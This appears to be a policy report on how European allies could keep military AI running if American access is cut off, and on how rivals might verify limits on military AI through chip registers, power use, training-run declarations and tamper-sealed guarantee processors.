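| **AI latency** | Moderate: engineers, data and shared compute | Weeks to months after a cut-off, if governments have prepared | Access to a usable model | Governments disagree about when to act, or the prepared model is out of date |
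| **Full stack** | $300 billion | A decade | Every layer, including chips | It arrives too late, or the money runs out |
| **Open standards** | Moderate: shared maintenance | Several years | The ability to repair and change command software | Members disagree, or companies keep their code |
| **Access guarantees** | Low | Months of negotiation | Software already installed | Washington overrides them, or the software ages |

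Ward-Jackson and McBride call the stack economically unfeasible. Spread over ten years, it would cost $30 billion a year. *Defending Europe, Deterring Russia* (Everts and Scazzieri, 2026) puts European military spending at €300 billion in 2022 and €436 billion in 2025, in 2021 prices, so the stack would take roughly a fifth of that increase. Governments could fund it if they prioritized it over tanks and shells.

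The schedule is a stronger objection. Some European intelligence services think Russia could pose a significant military challenge to NATO allies as early as 2027, and American and Chinese companies would keep improving their models during the decade of construction.

Economists such as Luis Garicano recommend instead that Europe stop trying to build frontier models and concentrate on adopting AI widely. This would be much cheaper, but it would leave Europe without a fallback in a crisis.

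### The latency proposal

Ward-Jackson and McBride offer latency as a middle course. They don't expect all of Europe to agree, so they would begin with a coalition of willing countries. Each would need a national base of open-source expertise, such as the AI company Mistral in France, the Sovereign Tech Agency in Germany or an enlarged AI Security Institute in Britain. The coalition would then need five things:

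1. **A flagship programme.** A permanent laboratory would adapt open-weight models by training them further on its own data, or by distilling them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Singapore's SEA-LION programme works this way, using Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen.
2. **Shared data and compute.** Members would keep specialised datasets, and enough computing power for serious training, on their own territory.
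3. **Engineers.** Europeans would need to know every step, from preparing data to testing and deployment, so that foreign suppliers were not the only ones who did.
4. **Practice in switching.** Governments would buy some open-source software and routinely change model suppliers.
5. **A trigger.** Members would agree on which events, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of remote access to a model, should start emergency work.

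Most of this would be useful in peacetime too, since the same engineers could build products for European companies. The hardest part is the trigger, for which Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5. The United States could veto any attempt by the North Atlantic Council to declare an American cut-off a crisis, so the coalition would have to decide outside NATO.

It would also have to cover losses of service that nobody can explain. When missile warnings failed to reach Kyiv in October 2026, Ukraine couldn't prove that Washington had withheld them. A rule based on the loss itself would avoid a dispute over the cause. For example, members could agree to switch whenever a service had been down, or below its tested standard, for 48 hours.

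### Does the comparison with Japan hold?

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large civilian nuclear industry, stocks of separated plutonium and the industrial capacity to build weapons fairly quickly. South Korea has debated adopting the same position. Ward-Jackson and McBride base their idea of latency on it. The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI works economically, because civilian industry pays for much of the preparation in both cases.

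Using AI latency would also be easier politically. Japan would have to leave or break the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb, but a French headquarters can change its language model without breaking any treaty.

The deterrent effect is much weaker, though, than that of a Japanese bomb, which would expose an attacker to enormous new harm. A replacement model would restore only part of what the allies had lost, and only if their sensors, guns and crews still worked.

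Plutonium also lasts for decades, while a model prepared in 2026 would be far behind by 2028 unless engineers kept replacing it. Europe would depend on foreign developers for many of the models it built on, since some of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, are Chinese. Nobody can take back a model that an ally has downloaded, but a Chinese developer could stop publishing models or hide a flaw in the next one that European engineers might not find.

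Finally, American protection might deter an attack on Japan while it was building a bomb. European allies would activate their latent capability when American protection was already in doubt, so they would need it to work on the first day.

### Which tasks need the frontier?

*Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (Kliman, 2026) recommends that the United States and Europe separate the military uses of AI and agree first on standards for those further from combat, such as logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data. Separating the uses also helps to show where a weaker model would be good enough. The times below are rough and assume that engineers, hardware and data are ready.

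| Task | Would a good-enough model do? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation and summaries** | Yes | Days to weeks |
| **Recognising vehicles in images** | Mostly, if the army has good pictures of its own | Weeks to months |
| **Guiding a jammed drone** | Yes, because the model must fit on the drone's own chip | Months |
| **Drafting plans for a staff** | Probably, if officers check the drafts | Months |
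| **Finding software flaws before an attacker does** | No | A weaker model stays months behind |

France already runs the first kind without an American supplier. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) describes GenIAl, a platform that the defence ministry opened to its staff in December 2024. It offers a chatbot, translation and summaries on the ministry's own network, using open-weight models that its engineers regularly update. GenIAl had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025.

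The French army has also built Berthier, a language model for staff officers. It summarises information and helps to prepare plans, according to Mediafax's *Franța testează tehnologia de luptă bazată pe AI*. Its use for office work is weaker evidence of how such models would perform in combat.

An artillery battery with shells for 40 targets a day loses little if its software finds 45 targets instead of 60. A weaker model matters more in cyber defence. If an attacker's frontier model finds 50 flaws in a ministry's network, and the ministry's older model has found and repaired 90% of them, five remain, and the attacker may need only one. Allies therefore have most reason to want frontier models for cyber defence, which is also where Washington restricted access in June 2026. They could reduce the risk by using American models to repair as many flaws as possible while they have access.

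### Replacing the software around the model

Replacing a command system such as Maven would take much longer than replacing a model. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, ruled out buying Maven for the time being. Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027* reports that he hopes for a prototype of another system in the second quarter of 2027 and expects full use in 2028. On that schedule Germany will need about two years, even in peacetime and with 30 tools to choose from.

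France began Arcadia, its own command system, in 2025. Boursorama's *Arcadia, l'écosystème numérique que la France veut faire émerger* puts the start of deployment at the end of 2027. Messaging and file-sharing will come first, and logistics and targeting later.

The latency proposal concentrates on models, but most of the delay in both timetables comes from connecting databases, sensors and weapons, testing the result and training staff. A coalition with an excellent laboratory but no command system of its own would still need years to replace Maven. If it already had a command system that accepted models from different suppliers, it might need only weeks to switch models.

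### Open code and guaranteed access

ECFR's proposal for a multinational authority, which would certify and distribute shared code, addresses this slower problem. NATO already has common rules for connecting national networks, called Federated Mission Networking, but members can disagree about who follows them. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French army, said in June that Arcadia met these standards but that they were not built into Maven. Palantir replied that Maven followed the standards' principles and that the company was working towards formal certification (Vlădescu, 2026, *Franța va testa cu NATO alternativa la Maven Smart, Arcadia*).

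Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, says he had to press Palantir to show that its system could work with other companies' products. NATO scheduled the first test of Maven alongside Arcadia for 27 October in Latvia. An independent authority could publish the results of such tests, so that buyers wouldn't have to rely on competing claims from a French general and an American company.

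Germany has gone further with one program, MissionOSBw, the software at the core of its uncrewed combat aircraft. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) reports that the defence company Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code on 4 November 2026. The German state owns the code, so the armed forces can change it or use it in later weapons without Helsing's consent.

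France's procurement agency is rewriting its contracts to demand open systems, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). A multinational authority could similarly hold code for several countries. It would need its own engineers, because staff who don't understand the code can't repair it in a war.

Access guarantees would be quicker to arrange. Palantir says it cannot block copies of its software that customers run on their own machines, or look at customers' data without their instruction, as quoted by the German news agency dpa-AFX in *Helsing fordert US-Rivale mit militärischer KI-Plattform heraus*. The assurance is useful, but it comes from the seller and doesn't promise updates.

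Jérôme Bordelles, a retired French general, also argues that the American Cloud Act gives Washington access to any data customers put into such companies' systems. The risk should be smaller if the customer alone holds the data and the passwords.

Palantir could give allies a stronger guarantee by depositing its source code with an independent agent, who would release it to them if updates stopped for 30 days. The company would then lose control of a valuable asset if it cut them off, just as Schelling's house buyer would lose his bet with a third party if he paid more than his stated limit. American export rules might forbid the deposit, so Washington would have to approve it in advance, and a later government could still try to block the release.

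### Preparing without a new model

Everts and Scazzieri want European forces to be able to plan, exercise and operate together with much less American support. Exercises could begin with the American software switched off without warning. In the earlier example, targeting software saved a battery only about ten minutes, because the battery still waited an hour for permission to fire. If its headquarters lost the software but cut that wait to 30 minutes, the battery would fire sooner than it did with the software and the hour's wait. Officers who had never practised without the software would probably lose far more than ten minutes.

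Communications need backups as well. Arcadia will put small servers in command posts, ships and vehicles, so that each can keep working when jamming cuts its link. Mediafax reports that the posts will connect to servers in the field as a mesh, instead of relying on a distant cloud. If jamming has a 30% chance of cutting any one link, a post with three independent links has less than a 3% chance of losing contact. The links are independent only if they are of different kinds, such as cable, satellite and radio. Kunertova's warning about the electromagnetic spectrum applies to a European system as much as to an American one.

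Allies could also pool their data. If ten countries each have 2,000 labelled pictures of Russian launchers, a laboratory with access to all of them has 20,000 to train a fallback model. Pooling requires common formats, agreed security rules and a copy of the data that stays in Europe. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* says that unmanaged separation between NATO's and the EU's approaches to military AI endangers readiness more than competition between them does. A European fallback model that couldn't read NATO's data would be one example.

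### What Europeans had funded by late 2026

The EU supports military research mainly through the European Defence Fund, which has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027. In February 2026 the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said the fund had granted €5.4 billion to 225 projects, including €800 million for military AI, according to Banker's *Фондът за отбрана на ЕС отпуска 5.4 млрд. евро за 225 проекта* (2026). That €800 million is about 0.3% of the estimated price of a full European stack.

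In April the European Commission selected another 57 projects, in AI and other fields, for €1.07 billion in funding (The Brussels Times, *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank*). In June it announced €100 million to buy shares in growing defence companies, with up to €30 million for each (The Brussels Times, *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*).

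France signed a framework agreement with Mistral on 16 December 2025. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* reports that the agreement runs for three years and that its value is undisclosed. Mistral will run its models on French infrastructure and train them further on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

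La Lettre's *Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards du programme anti-Palantir* (2026) estimates that Arcadia, France's military AI programme, will cost billions of euros. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) explains that France failed to win EU money for it because the project seemed too French, even with about ten manufacturers from several countries on the shortlist.

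German figures are harder to compare. In June 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reported that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract for software salvaged from a failed joint fighter project. In November, the procurement office put the programme at more than €220 million for two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft and two ground stations, according to News.at's *Helsing gegen Palantir* (2026). The two sums may cover different stages of the work. Britain and Germany plan to develop military AI together in 2027 (Euronews, *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI*, 2026).

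Helsing raised $1.8 billion from private investors in July 2026 and launched Clarity, a rival to Maven, on 11 November. Clarity runs on the customer's own computers and proposes a target only when several independent sources agree, so an army that lost some of its sensors would get fewer proposed targets. Helsing has not named any customers or prices, and Linnemann (2026) notes in *Clarity* that only use in operations will show whether the system speeds up analysis.

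Some of Helsing's new investors are American, though the company says it remains mostly European-owned. Kliman distinguishes operational sovereignty from industrial sovereignty and several other kinds. For deterrence, an army's ability to run its software without permission matters more than keeping the profits in Europe.

Smaller allies may exchange one dependence for another. Justel says European partners tell him they chose Maven because they had no alternative. If Estonia replaced Maven with Arcadia, Russia would have to guess whether Paris, instead of Washington, would keep Estonia's system running. Estonia could remove most of that doubt only if it had the code, the servers and the engineers to run the system on its own.

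## Which limits could rivals agree on and check?

An ally that can run its own command software is harder to defeat, but Moscow may also see it as more dangerous. Deterrence requires assurance as well as threats. In the running example, the fortified border failed to deter an adversary that saw a 10% chance of being attacked. If an agreement cut that estimate to 4%, waiting would be worth −0.8 to the adversary, compared with −1 for attacking, so it would hold back even though the balance of forces had not changed. A promise alone is unlikely to achieve this, because a government planning an attack would promise the same thing, so rivals look for limits they can check.

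### Counting warheads

Any limit needs a rule for what counts. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although some bombers can carry more than ten. The official total was therefore lower than the number of weapons each side could use, but both sides could verify it.

Under New START, inspectors visited US and Russian missile bases at short notice and counted the warheads on one missile of their choice. If a state had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors who checked ten missiles a year at random would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections of all kinds a year. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other of missile movements and launches, so that a routine test would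 not look like the start of a war. Hotlines let leaders ask about anything the notifications had not covered.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. They stress that experts on either side could repeat the measurement. No comparable test can show in advance what harm an AI model might do, because methods for examining a model's inner workings are still immature.

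### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on American and Russian nuclear forces. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries still have their hotline, a 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles, and satellites that can count silos and bombers. But satellites can't show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. If a country has 300 missiles that can each carry one to three warheads, a rival that relies on satellites knows only that the total is between 300 and 900.

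President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the U.S. and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts first, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage. An equal ceiling suited Washington and Moscow because their forces were about the same size. Extending that ceiling to China would let it more than double its arsenal, while a proportional cut for all three would keep its arsenal far smaller than theirs.

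Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no weapons cuts or negotiating timetable in their declaration. Talks on AI would also be between unequal parties, since China has less access to advanced chips than the United States.

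### What could rivals count in AI?

Nuclear treaties limited objects that were large, expensive and slow to build. Of the three parts of the AI triad, only compute resembles them, because anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm.

| | How it would work | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventories** | Factories report the chips they make, and inspectors look for them in data centres | Secret factories, smuggled chips and old stockpiles | Manufacturers keep sales records, but there is no international register |
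| **Power use** | Satellites and grid data show roughly how much electricity a site uses | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Analysts make estimates, but no treaty uses them |
| **Training runs** | Developers declare runs above a set number of operations | Undeclared runs and small models | EU law has a threshold, but rivals don't check each other's runs |
| **Hardware guarantees** | A processor attached to each AI chip confirms how the chip is used | Chips without the processor, or with one that somebody has tampered with | Some components only |

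A register of chips could start at the factories, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them. An inspector who looks for 100 declared chips at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would then know that the declaration was false, but not where the chips had gone.

Electricity use could help find hidden chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them would need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A hidden group of 5,000 would need only 7 megawatts, about as much as a factory. Power use is also weak evidence of a site's purpose. Large training runs can make demand rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips work in step, while demand from serving customers follows the time of day, but an operator could disguise either pattern with batteries.

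A limit on training runs would more directly address what rivals fear. EU law already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Even if the developer declared that run, inspectors would still have to find out what the chips did for the other eleven months of the year.

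A fixed limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate used earlier, then after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model that once needed nine times as much compute. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more civilian developers. The limit would still miss small models trained to imitate larger ones, because training the small models may take little compute.

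### Chips that report on themselves

In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a way to find out what AI chips have been used for. Each chip would come with a guarantee processor, sealed in an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could produce evidence about the chip's past work, for example that it had taken no part in an undeclared training run. It could also enforce rules on future work.

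Each government would worry that the other had built a hidden weakness into the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the processor together and justify every design choice, or that each bloc supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. A second processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The enclosure is harder to agree on, because engineers can't verify physical defences as rigorously as software.

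Rivals would also have to watch production. Under the proposal, officials from each bloc would be present in the factories, customers would receive devices at random, and an independent body would examine about one finished device in 1,000. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the examiners would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 10,000, enough for a large secret training run, they would almost certainly find one. The check protects much less well against theft, because an attacker may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the examiners would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

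Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of compute would escape the system, and rely on intelligence agencies to look for secret factories and data centres. They think governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly once they had agreed on it, but that a highly reliable one would take longer. Companies already sell some of the components, such as security modules, but mostly for commercial uses where attackers are less capable than a hostile state. Existing AI chips would need separate monitoring until they wore out. Armed forces would probably be the last to accept the processors, since few would want a rival to have helped design part of their targeting computers.

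### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed on principles and ways to talk. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to check that either country was complying.

In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". In the second week of November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were still establishing the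 channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, the US and Chinese governments still had to define a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Those details matter because one of the channel's main uses would be to warn the other side about an accident that looked like an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network and Washington reported it before Beijing noticed, the warning would be fairly believable, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would usually keep quiet. The same message sent a week after Beijing had found the intruder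 would be little more believable than a denial.

The next exchange was due in November. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as the 27th, and Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin on the 24th still treated it as upcoming. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, before the three-way summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing an understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi himself called only for AI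 to remain under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without describing them.

### Could anyone enforce limits on military AI?

According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither the US nor China has explained how it would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks what keeping humans in charge means in practice. If an officer approves an operation in the morning and software then chooses 500 targets, a person has approved the operation but none of the individual strikes. Even a precise rule would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight.

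Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the search for better checks. They define military AI arms control broadly, as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of AI for dangerous military uses. Oddly, they give MAIM as a prominent example, though it relies on threats of sabotage. They concede that private companies lead the field, much of the work is digital, and the technology may change before negotiators finish. They suggest it may be too early for limits because governments are still deciding what they want from military AI. Rivals could start with confidence-building measures, sharing information without reducing their military capabilities.

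Like nuclear treaties, an agreement on AI could be useful without anyone to enforce it. No court could make Russia readmit inspectors after 2023, but nuclear treaties were useful as long as each side could expect to discover serious cheating before it changed the balance, and could then respond in kind. Limits on chips might meet that standard, because a rival would need months to assemble a large secret cluster. A rule that officers must approve each strike would not, because a state that broke it would gain speed on the first day of a war. Human control over nuclear weapons is an easier promise to keep, since neither government has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war.

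Rivals could also agree on rules for behaviour that each side can observe. The American and Chinese armed forces already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they reviewed in Shanghai the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They could extend these to AI-controlled vessels, for example by setting a minimum distance from crewed ships. A captain could see whether such a vessel had come too close without knowing anything about its software.

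### Europe's place in the talks

NATO's European members belong to neither the American–Chinese dialogue nor the three-way nuclear talks. Lotz reports that the Shenzhen summit worried American allies, partly because they feared that Trump would stray beyond the subject of nuclear weapons. They could also be left out of the incident channel. If an American company's agent attacked a Chinese network from servers in Frankfurt, Beijing would warn Washington, and Berlin might learn of the incident only if Washington passed the warning on.

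European governments did not negotiate the 1987 missile treaty either, but they had more influence over it. The American missiles stood in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, and the Netherlands had prepared a base for them. All five countries had to agree to admit Soviet inspectors, and Washington consulted NATO through a special group during the negotiations. European governments could ask for similar consultations on AI. A chip register would also need European help, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its sales records would help inspectors find undeclared factories.

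European governments' influence over data centres may shrink. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, fewer of the sites an agreement would cover will be in Europe, and European governments will have less to offer in return for a say in the rules.
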